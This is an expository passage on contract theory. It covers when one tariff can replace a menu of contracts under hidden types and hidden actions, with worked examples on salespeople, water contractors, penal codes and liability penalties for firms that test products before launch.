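The principal can always replace the report with a menu of all the schedules and let the agent pick one before acting. An agent of type θ can then combine any schedule with any action, but the right-hand side of the inequality already covers every such combination, so picking t_θ and taking x(θ) is still a best choice. The agent does not need the recommendation either, because each type can work out its best action under the schedule it picks. The argument assumes nothing about the outcomes, so it holds however little they reveal.

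If the direct mechanism draws schedules at random, the menu must contain lotteries over schedules. The agent picks a lottery, learns which schedule was drawn, and then acts. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* that no mechanism does better than such a menu. This follows from the version of the revelation principle in Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*.

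A menu can replace the report only if the principal has nothing left to decide. Han and Xiong's *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment* (2026) studies contracts that fix some terms and leave others to the principal's later discretion, such as a job with a fixed salary and an open workload. Two reports can lead to the same salary but different workloads, because the firm learns different things about the worker from each. A plain menu of salaries loses this difference, so Han and Xiong attach to each entry a non-binding recommendation for the later decision. Discretion does no harm, however, if it only adjusts a fixed number within limits. Suppose an insurer may adjust a premium by up to 25 per cent and would be tempted to charge more than the 1,000 dollars it intends. It can set the basic premium at 800 dollars, so that the largest permitted increase brings it to 1,000.

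### A plan that no single tariff can implement

Reducing the menu to one tariff is a separate step that can fail. Suppose an employer has two types of salesperson, who succeed with the following probabilities. Dollar amounts are in thousands.

| | Without effort | With effort | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| High type | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The employer offers a choice between 5 for certain and 10 on success. Each type's expected payoff, after the cost of any effort, is:

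| | 5 for certain, no effort | 5 for certain, effort | 10 on success, no effort | 10 on success, effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| High type | 5 | 2.3 | 6 | 6.3 |

The low type takes the certain payment, makes no effort and succeeds with probability 0.4. The high type takes the bonus, makes the effort and succeeds with probability 0.9.

Now suppose the employer may post only one tariff, which pays b more for success than for failure. The pay for failure does not affect effort, since the agent receives that amount either way. Effort raises the low type's expected pay by 0.1b, so the low type refrains from it only if b is at most 8. Effort raises the high type's expected pay by 0.3b, so the high type makes it only if b is at least 9. If b is below 8, neither type makes an effort. Between 8 and 9 only the low type does, and above 9 both do. A single tariff can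 therefore bring about every combination of efforts except the one the menu achieves, in which only the high type makes an effort.

Merging the two schedules by keeping the higher pay for each outcome gives 5 for failure and 10 for success. The extra pay for success is then only 5, so neither type makes an effort. With one agent of each type, the expected wage bill rises from 14 to 15, while the expected number of successes falls from 1.3 to 1.

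Both types can succeed, and a single tariff must pay them the same amount for success. The menu pays the low type 5 whether it succeeds or fails, and the high type 10 for success and nothing for failure. The low type does not want the high type's schedule because it must choose before it knows the outcome and would fail at least half the time. The first step of the classic proof rules out such differences in payment when actions are observed, but it does not hold here. Identifiability, the condition under which Poggi and Strulovici restore the single tariff, rules out this kind of overlap in the outcomes that different types can produce. More outcomes can also help if effort shifts their probabilities differently for different types, since the tariff then has more payments to set.

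The conflict also shows up in a test like Rochet's. Suppose one high type stops making an effort and three low types start. The expected number of successes falls by 0.3 and then rises by 3 × 0.1, so any single tariff pays the four agents the same expected total. But their total cost of effort falls from 2.7 to 2.4. Together they gain 0.3 whatever the tariff is, so at least one of them must gain by abandoning the plan. With finitely many types, actions and outcomes, a standard theorem on linear inequalities shows that a single tariff can implement a plan if and only if no combination of deviations leaves the total probability of every outcome unchanged and makes the agents better off in total. The test does not rule out the menu, because the menu pays the low and high types on different schedules.

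### Lying and shirking together

Menus are harder to check when the action is hidden, because an agent can pick another type's schedule and then take an action the designer did not intend for that schedule. Economists call this a double deviation.

Suppose the employer can charge for failure and wants both types to make an effort. It offers the low type 4.8 on success with a charge of 3.2 on failure, and the high type 5 on success with a charge of 4 on failure. A high type that picks its own schedule expects 1.4, whether or not it makes the effort. If it picks the low type's schedule and makes the effort, it expects 1.3. The high type therefore gains nothing by only lying or only shirking, but if it picks the low type's schedule and makes no effort, it expects 1.6.

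For this reason, conditions that are sufficient when the principal sees the action are not sufficient when it is hidden. Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, study risk-averse agents whose abilities vary continuously. With observed effort and this kind of cost, it is enough that abler people work harder. With hidden effort, abler people must work so much harder that their marginal cost of effort is higher than that of less able people. Otherwise someone might pick the schedule meant for a slightly less able person and then work harder than the principal planned for that person. Chade and Swinkels prove that this condition is sufficient, and that it is also necessary when the probabilities of the outcomes change linearly with effort, as in any case with only two outcomes.

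The condition makes the problem easier to solve. The analyst first finds the cheapest schedule that gets a given type to make a given effort at a given payoff, ignoring the other types. The analyst then uses the cost of that schedule in an ordinary problem with hidden types and observed effort. If the solution satisfies the condition, it also solves the full problem, and every schedule in the best menu has the same form as in a problem with hidden actions alone.

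Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, study agents who can choose any probability distribution over output, at a cost that depends on their type. Their mechanism specifies what each type should do under its own schedule and under any other type's schedule it might pick. A more able agent can achieve the same distribution at a lower cost, and the saving per unit of ability determines how payoffs must rise with type. The mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if four conditions hold.

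- Each type's payoff rises with ability at the rate of the saving on its own planned action. This is the envelope condition from Rochet's problem.
- Between any two types, these savings add up to at least as much as they would if every type in between had picked the schedule of the type at the starting point and done its best under it.
- Each type's schedule makes its planned action optimal.
- The action specified after a misreport is optimal for the agent who has misreported.

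The savings condition comes from tracking what a type loses by picking another type's schedule. The type the schedule is meant for loses nothing. As ability moves away from that type's, the loss changes at a rate equal to the difference between the savings under honesty and under the misreport. The accumulated loss must never be negative. If the principal saw the action, a misreporting agent would have to take the action meant for the reported type, and the condition would be the usual one for hidden types.

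The problem is more tractable when agents can choose any distribution of output. The planned distribution then determines the pay for every output that can occur under it, up to a constant, and the first condition fixes the constant. An analyst can therefore start from a plan of actions, compute the schedules, work out what each type would do under every schedule, and check the savings condition.

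### A single tariff can be the best choice even so

Even when no single tariff implements a plan, the best single tariff may earn the principal more than the plan would, by bringing about different actions. Suppose a success is worth 50 to the employer in the sales example, wages cannot be negative, and there is one agent of each type. The cheapest menu that leads the low type to succeed with probability 0.4 and the high type with probability 0.9 offers a choice between 3.7 for certain and 9 on success. The certain payment cannot be lower because the low type could get 4.5 − 0.8 = 3.7 by choosing the bonus and making an effort. The employer expects 1.3 successes, worth 65, and expects to pay 11.8 and keep 53.2.

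If the employer withdraws the certain payment and offers everyone 9 on success, the low type makes an effort too. The employer then expects 1.4 successes, worth 70, pays 12.6 and keeps 57.4, a gain of 4.2. Of this gain, 4.1 comes from the low type's effort, which raises its chance of success by 0.1, and each success leaves the employer 41 after the bonus. The other 0.1 comes from lower pay, since even without effort the low type would expect only 3.6 from the bonus, 0.1 less than the certain payment.

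Gottlieb and Moreira's *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (2022) proves that this happens generally. If both sides are risk neutral, payments cannot be negative, the least costly effort costs nothing, and there are only two outcomes, the principal's best mechanism is a single contract, however many types there are and whatever they know. Starting from any menu worth considering, the principal gains by removing every contract except the one with the largest bonus. Agents pick the contract that pays them most for what they intend to do, so removing contracts can only lower their pay for the same effort. The larger bonus also makes them succeed more often.

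With more than two outcomes, the result requires effort to shift the probabilities of the outcomes in the same proportions for every type. All types then agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. The result also holds under small departures from this condition, except in special cases. If, in addition, the principal's profit must never fall as output rises and higher output is stronger evidence of effort, the best contract is a debt contract, in which the principal takes all output up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest.

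Gottlieb and Moreira offer this as one reason why menus are rare in procurement, even though much of the theory recommends them. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis found that nearly all construction contracts are variants of a fixed price or of reimbursed costs plus a fee, but they attributed this simplicity to the cost of writing a contract that covers every contingency. Both explanations predict short menus, so the rarity of menus doesn't show which is right.

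### One tariff can implement the plan and still cost too much

A single tariff can also lead everybody to the planned actions but cost more than a menu, as in an example by Gottlieb and Moreira. In its smallest version, a salesperson of either type who makes no effort brings the firm no order with probability ½, a domestic order with probability ¼ and an export order with probability ¼. Effort costs ½ and lowers the chance of no order to ¼ for both types. It raises one type's chance of a domestic order to ½ and the other type's chance of an export order to ½.

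The firm can let each salesperson choose which kind of order earns a payment of 2. Each picks the kind they are good at, makes the effort and expects to be paid 1. A single tariff must pay at least 2 for each kind of order, domestic and export, to motivate both types. Everybody makes the effort, but each expects to be paid 1.5, because the firm also pays for orders that come in by luck. With more kinds of order and one type of salesperson for each, the single tariff costs almost twice as much as the menu.

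Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, found cases in which the best menu earns nearly twice as much as the best single contract. Guruganesh and colleagues (2023) showed that the ratio of the two profits has no upper limit. With only three types, it can grow in proportion to the number of actions, and with only two actions, it can grow with the logarithm of the number of types. Both results are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical employer would lose by offering a single contract. In the numerical examples of *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026), a menu for two types is always at least as good as a single contract, but in some regions the difference is small.

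Restricting the form of the contract can make a menu useless. If every contract pays the agent a fixed share of revenue, all types pick the largest share on the menu, and the principal might as well offer only that share. Lotteries over shares can still separate the types, and Guruganesh and colleagues show that the gain from using them can grow in proportion to the number of types. The best menu of lotteries sometimes includes shares above 100 per cent, on which the principal is certain to lose money. Efficient algorithms can compute the best menu of lotteries over contracts, but finding the best single contract is computationally hard.

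### When agents can pay for failure or stay away

Gottlieb and Moreira's result requires that payments cannot be negative, because then every type still participates when the principal removes a contract. Without this limit, a menu can beat a single contract even with two outcomes. Suppose a success in the sales example is worth only 20, the employer can charge for failure, and each type can refuse the job, in which case both sides get nothing. The employer's best menu has two contracts. The first has no pay and no charge, and the second pays 3.6 for success and charges 5.4 for failure. The low type takes the first and makes no effort, and the high type takes the second and makes the effort. Neither type gets more than it would by refusing, and the employer keeps 23.3.

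The best single tariff pays 5.3 on success and charges 3.7 on failure. Both types make the effort under it. The low type gains nothing, the high type gains 1.7, and the employer keeps 22.8. The employer's best plan in this example is therefore the one that no single tariff can implement.

*Supplement to "Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard"* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) shows that separate contracts can also be best when payments cannot be negative, if some types would otherwise stay away because even the lowest effort is a burden to them. Risk aversion also weakens the case for a single contract, because removing a contract with a small bonus takes away a cautious agent's protection from bad luck.

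Even where a menu helps, it may need only a few contracts. Gottlieb and Moreira's *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2011) studies a model with two effort levels and two outcomes, in which agents differ continuously in their chances of success with and without effort. Agents with low chances receive a constant payment and gain nothing from their private information. If agents are risk neutral, success adds at most twice the cost of effort to output, and the distribution of types satisfies a further condition, the best menu has at most three contracts. Each additional contract gives agents another way to pass as a different type, and the principal has to pay them not to do so.

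### When a menu has no value

Nahum Melumad and Stefan Reichelstein had already studied the question in *Value of communication in agencies* (1989), for an agent who has private information before signing a contract. They show that under some conditions a menu does no better than a single contract that depends only on an outcome both sides observe, because the need to make each type pick its own contract is too restrictive. They also find cases where a menu is valuable because it allows more efficient incentives.

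A case with two outcomes shows how the restriction can arise. Suppose the agent is risk neutral, can choose any probability of success, and has private information only about the cost of each probability. If a contract pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for success, its expected payment rises linearly with the probability of success. An agent offered several such contracts picks the one with the highest expected payment at the probability it plans to choose. Agents who succeed more often therefore get larger bonuses, whatever the menu. If the principal would like to give abler agents smaller bonuses, the best it can do may be to give every agent the same bonus.

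In one example from Castro-Pires and colleagues, a principal who saw the actions would choose a plan in which abler agents succeed more often. To carry out that plan with hidden actions, the principal would have to lower the bonus as ability increases over part of the range, which gives abler agents a reason to pick other contracts. The best mechanism instead offers all types the same contract. Compared with the plan for observed actions, the least able agents succeed less often and some of the abler ones succeed more often. The example places no limit on payments. In another example, the principal offers two contracts, a constant wage for the less productive agents and a pure bonus for the rest.

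Gottlieb and Moreira group Melumad and Reichelstein with other papers that find that, under certain conditions, the principal does as well as if the outcome revealed the action without noise. In those papers, the agents know more than the principal about the cost of effort but not about the chances of success, and they have no limited liability. In the sales example, the types also differ in their chances of success. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, also finds cases in which a single contract is best, for agents who choose the whole distribution of output and cannot receive negative payments.

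### A single income tax with hidden effort

In Mirrlees's model, income reveals the action exactly. Castro-Pires and colleagues ask whether one tax schedule is still enough if people can choose any probability distribution over their income and the government sees only the income that results. They assume that people dislike risk and that a risky income takes more effort to earn than its average for certain. The best menu then gives each type a definite income, and a single tax schedule implements the same actions and is the government's best choice.

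Definite incomes alone do not guarantee this. Under a menu, each schedule can prohibitively tax every income except the one planned for its type. A single schedule must leave all the planned incomes at their ordinary tax, so a person could gamble between the incomes planned for two other types. In this model, a gamble's cost is the average of the costs of earning each of its possible incomes for certain. Its payoff is therefore the average of the payoffs from those incomes, none of which exceeds the payoff from the person's own planned income.

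With other costs, a type can gain by randomizing its output. Suppose one type's cost is half the square of its average output, and another type's cost is a quarter of the square. The principal wants the first type to produce 0 and the second to produce 2. A menu can achieve this with one contract that never pays anything and another that pays 2 for an output of 2 and charges heavily for anything less. A single tariff cannot impose that charge on an output of 0, because the first type is meant to produce 0. If the tariff pays 2 for an output of 2, the first type can toss a coin between 0 and 2, which brings an expected payment of 1 at a cost of 0.5. Lowering the payment does not help, because for any positive payment, the first type can choose a small enough chance of producing 2 that its expected payment exceeds its cost.

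## Identifiable actions: the condition that restores a single tariff

The salespeople in the earlier example needed a menu because an order looks the same to the employer whether or not effort went into it. If the employer could infer the action from the outcome, it could merge the schedules again. An action's outcome could still be random, as long as no outcome could result from two actions that the employer needs to tell apart.

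Francisco Poggi and Bruno Strulovici turned this idea into a general condition in a paper dating from 2020. Strulovici (2024), in *A Taxation Principle with Non-Contractible Events*, gives the example of a reckless agent whom the principal can fine only if the recklessness causes a visible accident. In 2026, Strulovici still lists the work as a working paper, now titled *A Taxation Principle for Non-Contractible and Non-Observable Events*.

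### Dividing actions into groups

Poggi and Strulovici restate the definition in their liability paper. An incentive compatible mechanism is identifiable if an analyst can divide all the actions open to the agent into groups that meet two conditions:

- No shared outcomes: if an action in one group can lead to some observable outcome, no action in any other group can lead to it.
- Same action: all types that take an action from a given group under the mechanism take the same one.

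An observable outcome here is something the principal sees after the trigger event. Drivers at every speed usually get home safely, so "no accident" is a possible outcome at every speed. This overlap does not matter because the principal collects nothing when there is no accident.

Suppose the state wants to influence how fast people drive but can fine them only after a crash. If every car carries a recorder that investigators can read, each speed leaves a distinct trace and forms its own group. A group with one action always meets the same-action condition, so every incentive compatible mechanism is identifiable. If crashes destroy all evidence of speed, every speed can lead to the same outcome, so all speeds belong in one group. Then only mechanisms that have everybody drive at the same speed are identifiable.

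Imperfect evidence can divide speeds into separate groups or leave them all in one. A recorder that shows only whether the car was doing more than 100 kilometres per hour creates two groups. If investigators instead estimate the speed from skid marks, with an error of up to 5 kilometres per hour, cars doing 90 and 98 could both produce an estimate of 94, and cars doing 98 and 106 could both produce an estimate of 102. Continuing in this way links every speed to every other, so all speeds end up in one group. With a smaller error, it takes more steps to link the same speeds, but they still end up in one group.

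The same procedure works for any set of actions. The analyst links any two actions that can lead to the same outcome and puts all actions joined by a chain of links into one group. Any other division in which no two groups share an outcome must also keep linked actions together, so it can only merge these groups into larger ones. Larger groups only make the same-action condition harder to meet, so the analyst needs to check only this division.

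Identifiability also depends on actions that nobody takes under the plan. In an earlier example, the principal wanted one type to produce 0 and another to produce 2. Those outputs are easy to tell apart, but a coin toss between them can produce either, which links the two actions. The two types therefore take different actions from the same group, so the mechanism is not identifiable. The same coin toss was the deviation that made every single tariff fail in that example.

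A link of this kind causes a small difficulty in Poggi and Strulovici's own application, in which a firm investigates its product and then launches it or drops it. They group the firm's strategies by the strength of evidence at which it launches, and put all other strategies into one remaining group. Some strategies in that group, such as launching only on strong evidence in the first year and accepting weaker evidence later, can share outcomes with the other groups. Strictly speaking, the mechanism is identifiable only if the analyst leaves such strategies out. Leaving them out is harmless because, under a tariff on evidence, the value of investigating further depends on what the firm has found so far and not on how long it has been looking, so some fixed launch level is at least as good as a changing one.

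### Copying one schedule for each group

Poggi and Strulovici apply the general theorem in the liability paper without repeating its proof. The reconstruction below extends that paper's argument for product launches, and their general proof may differ.

Start from an identifiable mechanism that gives type θ the schedule t_θ and recommends the action x(θ). As before, V(x, t, θ) is type θ's expected payoff from action x under schedule t, and U(θ) is its expected payoff from reporting honestly and following the recommendation. For each group that contains a recommended action, choose one type whose recommended action is in the group and call it the group's representative, r. Then copy the representative's schedule t_r onto all the outcomes that the group can produce. If a group contains no recommended action, copy any type's schedule onto its outcomes. Since groups share no outcomes, every outcome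 gets exactly one charge, and these charges form a single tariff, T.

Now suppose type θ considers some action x′. Every outcome that x′ can lead to carries a charge from the same schedule, the one copied for the group of x′. Writing t_r for that schedule,

V(x′, T, θ) = V(x′, t_r, θ) ≤ U(θ).

The inequality holds because type θ could already have reported r and then taken x′, and incentive compatibility rules out a gain from that double deviation. No action under the tariff therefore gives any type more than it got under the original mechanism. This step fails for the salespeople because their merged schedule combined the pay for failure from one contract with the pay for success from another, and no report would have given them both.

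It remains to show that the intended action still gives type θ the full U(θ). The representative gets its full payoff because it faces its own schedule at that action. Any other type in the group also takes the representative's action, x_r, but now faces the representative's schedule instead of its own. Its payoff stays the same in two cases.

In one case, the probabilities of the outcomes depend only on the action, and money enters payoffs additively. Type θ could have reported r and still taken x_r. The worth of the action would have been the same, so its own schedule cannot carry a higher expected charge:

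Σ p(y | x_r) t_θ(y) ≤ Σ p(y | x_r) t_r(y).

The representative could likewise have reported θ, which gives the opposite inequality. The two schedules therefore charge the same on average for x_r, though they may differ at every outcome. The argument also works for people who dislike risk, as long as they all dislike it equally. Otherwise a cautious worker who had picked 6 for certain would be worse off under the schedule of a bolder worker who had picked a gamble.

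In the other case, only one of the outcomes that x_r can lead to carries a charge. Every type with any chance of reaching that outcome wants the charge to be as low as possible. If two types in the group faced different charges, the one with the higher charge would claim to be the other. This is the opening step of the classic proof, with the trace in place of the action. The argument doesn't require additive payoffs or equal probabilities, and Poggi and Strulovici use it for firms that launch on the same evidence.

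With additive payoffs, the two cases combine into a broader one. A type may affect how likely the trigger event is, provided it does not affect what the principal sees afterwards. Let λ(θ) be type θ's chance of a trigger event after x_r, and let q(y) be the probability that the evidence is then y. The expected charge under a schedule t is

λ(θ) × Σ q(y) t(y).

The factor λ(θ) does not depend on which schedule the type picks, so all types with a positive λ rank the schedules in the same order. This holds even if a clumsy driver crashes more often than a skilled one at the same speed, as long as their crashes leave the same kind of evidence.

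In the classic proof, the principal has to put a prohibitive charge on every action that no type is meant to take. The tariff T needs no such charges, because the direct mechanism's schedules already cover every outcome and each charge in T comes from one of them. T therefore satisfies any legal cap on penalties that the original schedules satisfied. The same is true of the rule that the principal can pay the agent but not charge the agent, which Dütting and colleagues call limited liability. T also creates no new ties, since a type that strictly preferred its own action to every double deviation still does. In the launch problem, Poggi and Strulovici instead set the penalty at its legal maximum for all evidence on which no firm should launch. This works too, because a higher charge on outcomes that the intended actions never produce can only make deviations less attractive.

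### Wells and tanks

Suppose a water agency pays contractors to drill wells or build tanks. It sees what a contractor has built and whether it works, but not whether the contractor worked carefully. Care doubles the chance of success, from 0.25 to 0.5 for a well and from 0.4 to 0.8 for a tank. Hasty work costs a contractor nothing. Careful work has the following costs, in thousands of dollars:

| | Careful well | Careful tank |
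|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | 5 |
| Type B | 1.5 | 5 |
| Type C | 3 | 2 |

The agency wants A and B to drill careful wells and C to build a careful tank. It asks each contractor for their type and pays according to these schedules:

| Reported type | Well with water | Dry well | Sound tank | Leaking tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Wells and tanks share no outcomes, and A and B take the same action, so the mechanism is identifiable. The schedules for A and B look different, but both pay 6 on average for a careful well. Copying A's pay for wells and C's pay for tanks gives a tariff of 10 for a well with water, 2 for a dry well, 10 for a sound tank and nothing for a leaking one. The contractors' expected payoffs, after the cost of care, are then:

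| | Careful well | Hasty well | Careful tank | Hasty tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Type B | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Type C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Each contractor does the intended work and earns as much as before. Copying B's pay for wells would also have worked.

The agency has to copy a group's schedule in full. If it merged the schedules by keeping the better pay at each outcome, as the shop could safely do with its prices, it would pay 12 for a well with water and 2 for a dry one. The contractors would still do the intended work, but a careful well would cost the agency 7 on average instead of 6.

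### The same action with different odds

The copying step can fail when the probabilities of outcomes depend on the type, even if every type takes the same action. Suppose three types of worker take the same action and succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The firm lets each worker choose between a certain payment of 6 and a payment of 10 only on success. The second option is worth 2, 5 and 8 to the three types, so their payoffs are 6, 6 and 8. The mechanism is identifiable because there is only one action.

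No single schedule gives the workers these payoffs. If the firm pays f for failure and s for success, a worker who succeeds with probability p expects f + p(s − f). This is linear in p, so the middle worker would have to get the average of what the other two get. That average is 7, but the middle worker gets 6 from the menu.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, place this in a general theory of paying people for what they know. Each schedule gives an expected payoff that is linear in the agent's type, so an agent who can choose among several schedules gets the highest of several lines, which makes a convex curve. One of their cases is an expert who reports the probability of an event and receives a score once the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster who announces a probability q of rain gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it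 stays dry. Honest forecasters who think rain has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 then expect 0.84, 0.75 and 0.84. One fixed payment for rain and another for dry weather could not produce these expected scores, and would give the forecaster no reason to reveal anything. Frongillo and Kash also show that the curve must be linear across any set of types that share a report. One schedule can therefore replace a group's menu without changing anybody's payoff only if the payoffs from that menu already lie on a line.

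If the three workers have no other job to go to, they do the same work under any schedule, and only their pay depends on it. If they do have other jobs to go to, their behaviour can change too. Suppose they could earn 5.7, 6.5 and 7.7 elsewhere, respectively, and the plan is for the middle worker to take the other job while the firm employs the other two. The menu achieves this because it gives the middle worker only 6 and the others 6 and 8. A single schedule that keeps the others must give them at least 5.7 and 7.7. It then gives the middle worker at least 6.7, so that worker joins the firm too. The mechanism is identifiable, since the firm can see who works for it and all its workers do the same thing, yet no single tariff implements the plan. Identifiability is therefore enough only with an added premise like those in the proof, either that the types in a group have the same odds or that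 only one of the outcomes carries a charge.

With only the 0.2 and 0.8 types, a single schedule can match the menu. Paying about 5.33 for failure and 8.67 for success gives them expected payments of 6 and 8. The firm could not find this schedule by copying a contract from the menu, because the certain payment would give the 0.8 type 6 instead of 8, and the bonus would give the 0.2 type 2 instead of 6. With two outcomes, a schedule has two payments to set, which is enough to match two types' payoffs but usually not three.

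### When a tariff works without identifiability

Identifiability is sufficient but not necessary. Some mechanisms assign everybody the same schedule from the start, and those are tariffs however little the outcomes reveal. Suppose the water agency wants A to drill carefully and B to drill hastily. It can pay 8 for a well with water, 3 for a dry one, and the same as before for tanks. Care raises the expected pay for a well by 1.25, which is more than it costs A and less than it costs B. C still prefers to build a careful tank. The same-action condition fails because A and B take different actions that can both lead to either kind of well, but a single tariff still works.

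The same-action condition is also unnecessary when each group has only one outcome that can be charged for. Suppose the recorder shows only whether a car was going faster than 100, and a mechanism leads one driver to drive at 110 and another at 130. If their fines for a crash above 100 differed, the driver with the higher fine could claim to be the other type and still drive at the same speed. The fines must therefore be equal, and a tariff with one fine above 100 and one below it leaves both drivers' choices unchanged.

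Poggi and Strulovici's main theorem on product launches does not require the mechanism to be identifiable. Two firms may launch on the same evidence but differ in how much bad news they need before they drop the product. Their strategies differ but leave the same trace, so the mechanism is not identifiable. The theorem covers these firms, but the corollary that Poggi and Strulovici derive from identifiability applies only if every type launches on different evidence.

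Whether a mechanism counts as identifiable can depend on what the analyst calls an action. In Mirrlees's model, people of different ability can earn the same income by working for different amounts of time. If the action is the time worked, different actions share outcomes, and these overlaps link all the actions. If the action is the income earned, each action has its own outcome. Both definitions describe the same choices by the same people, and one tax schedule is enough under either.

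The condition is appealing because checking it takes little information. The exact test for whether a single tariff can implement a plan, described earlier for the salespeople, requires every type's payoffs and probabilities, whereas checking identifiability requires only the plan and a list of the outcomes each action can lead to. The premises about odds and charges require a little more information, but a legislator or regulator could often judge them without estimating anyone's payoff.

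### Crime and privately known propensities

Strulovici mentions two applications of the theorem. In one, an agent with private information chooses which experiments to run, like the firm that tests its product. In the other, people decide whether to commit a crime. Each privately knows their own propensity for crime, and the state can punish only the offences it detects.

Suppose people can stay honest, shoplift or burgle, and a court that convicts someone knows which offence they committed. People differ in what they would gain from each offence and in how likely they are to be caught. A direct mechanism would ask everybody in advance how tempted they are to steal and set each person's sentences for shoplifting and burglary according to the answer. The theorem implies that the state gains nothing by asking, because a single penal code with one sentence for each offence leads to the same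 behaviour.

The reasoning is the same as for a single charged outcome. Suppose one burglar is caught one time in five and another is caught half the time. Both prefer a shorter sentence for burglary. If their answers led to sentences of three years and two years, the burglar facing three years would give the other's answer. Every type that burgles under the mechanism must therefore face the same sentence for burglary, and the same holds for shoplifting. The two burglars need not value money or freedom in the same way.

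The conclusion is less secure if the sentence also depends on circumstances that vary with the type of burglar. Suppose the court learns whether anyone was at home, and that someone was at home in 20 per cent of the burglaries for which a skilled burglar is convicted, 50 per cent for an average burglar and 80 per cent for a clumsy one. People choose in advance between a fixed scheme, which gives three years in every case, and a variable scheme, which gives one year if the house was empty and five if it was not. If they care about the expected number of years, the skilled burglar picks the variable scheme and expects 1.8 years after a conviction, the clumsy burglar picks the fixed scheme and expects 3, and the average burglar expects 3 under either. A single code that gave the skilled and clumsy burglars the same expected sentences as before would give the average one 2.4 years, so some average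 burglars deterred by the choice of schemes might now offend.

The theorem makes questions redundant only if they are asked before the crime. A defendant considering a plea bargain already knows whether they committed the offence, and chooses between a certain sentence and the risk of a trial. The guilty usually face a higher risk of conviction than the innocent, so the certain sentence appeals to them more, and a defendant's choice can give the court information about guilt that the penal code alone could not.

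## Liability: penalties that can be charged only after damage

Courts hold firms liable only for products that do harm. In 2019 a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with the dangers of lead paint. The case concerned the decades before lead paint was banned in 1978, and rested on the accusation that paint makers had known about the dangers long before the ban. Poggi and Strulovici start from this case and ask what penalties would make firms investigate their products enough. A court can hardly find out what a firm privately suspected, but it may be able to find out how thoroughly the firm investigated.

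### A firm that tests before it launches

In their model a product is either dangerous (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). The firm's type θ is the probability it privately assigns to danger before it has run any tests. It then watches a noisy signal X, which one can think of as the running result of those tests. The signal starts at zero, and drifts up by one unit per unit of time if the product is dangerous and down by one if it is safe:

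X_t = (2y − 1)t + σB_t.

Here B_t is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Testing costs c per unit of time. The firm can stop testing at any time, and then either launches the product (d = 1) or abandons it (d = 0).

A launch earns the firm a profit π. If the product is dangerous, it also causes a harm of L. Only then does the regulator see anything, namely the last value x that the signal took before the launch, and only then can it levy a penalty ψ(x), which the law caps at some amount l below L. After τ units of testing, the firm's payoff is

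d(π − yψ) − cτ,

and the regulator's objective is

d(β − yL) − cτ,

where β is the social benefit of the product.

When the signal stands at x, the firm puts the probability of danger at

p(x) = θe^(2x/σ²) / (θe^(2x/σ²) + 1 − θ).

The signal x multiplies the odds of danger by e^(2x/σ²), which is 0.135 when σ = 1 and the signal is −1. A firm with a prior of 0.5 starts from odds of 1 to 1, so after this signal it puts the danger at 12 per cent. A firm with a prior of 0.8 starts from 4 to 1 and puts it at 35 per cent, although the regulator would see the same signal in both cases.

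With no penalty, or a uniform penalty of at most π, every firm would launch immediately. Launching is then at least as good as abandoning even if the product is certainly dangerous, so the firm has no use for the information.

Suppose the profit is 10, the cap 20, the social benefit 15 and the harm 100, all in millions of dollars, with c = 1 and σ = 1. If the regulator charges the full 20 after any damage, a firm launches once its estimate of the probability of danger falls to 6.4 per cent and gives up once it rises to 93.6 per cent. These thresholds do not depend on the prior, but the signals needed to reach them do. A firm with a prior of 0.5 launches when its signal reaches −1.34, while a firm with a prior of 0.8 launches only at −2.04.

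### Why the regulator need not ask for the prior

In a direct mechanism, the firm would report its type θ before testing and be assigned a testing strategy and a penalty schedule ψ_θ. Poggi and Strulovici consider mechanisms in which each type launches when the signal falls to some point x_θ and abandons the product when the signal rises to some higher point. This restriction excludes schedules that reward firms for launching on bad evidence. The signal moves continuously, so if damage follows a launch, the regulator sees exactly x_θ.

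Poggi and Strulovici prove that a single tariff can replace any such mechanism that is incentive compatible. The first step is to raise every penalty in every schedule to the cap, except the penalty ψ_θ(x_θ) that type θ faces at its own launch point. Type θ never launches anywhere else, so the higher penalties can only make deviations less attractive, and the mechanism remains incentive compatible.

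Types that launch at the same point and think damage possible there must also face the same penalty for it. If one type would pay 13 after damage and the other 9, the first could report the other type, follow its own testing plan, and pay 9 instead.

The regulator can now publish one tariff, which charges this common penalty at each launch point and the cap l everywhere else. Poggi and Strulovici leave the reader to check that this tariff gives the firm no profitable new strategy. The check is needed because merging schedules gave the salespeople in the earlier example a combination that no single report had offered. Here a firm might plan to launch sometimes at one type's launch point and sometimes at another's. But under a tariff on evidence, some fixed launch point is always at least as good as a changing one. The signal starts at zero and has to pass the higher of two launch points on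 its way down to the lower, so a firm that always makes the same choice at the higher point launches at no more than one of them. If the firm also planned to launch after the signal had risen, it would pay l, as it would have under any report. Every strategy worth considering was therefore already available under some report at the same penalties, and gives the firm no more than honesty did.

In the worked case, suppose the regulator charges a firm that reports 0.5 a penalty of 13 for launching at −1.8, and a firm that reports 0.8 a penalty of 5 for launching at −2.2. Either firm pays 20 if it launches anywhere other than the point set for its report. Both types then report honestly and launch where the regulator intends. The single tariff charges 13 at −1.8, 5 at −2.2 and 20 elsewhere, and both types launch at the same points.

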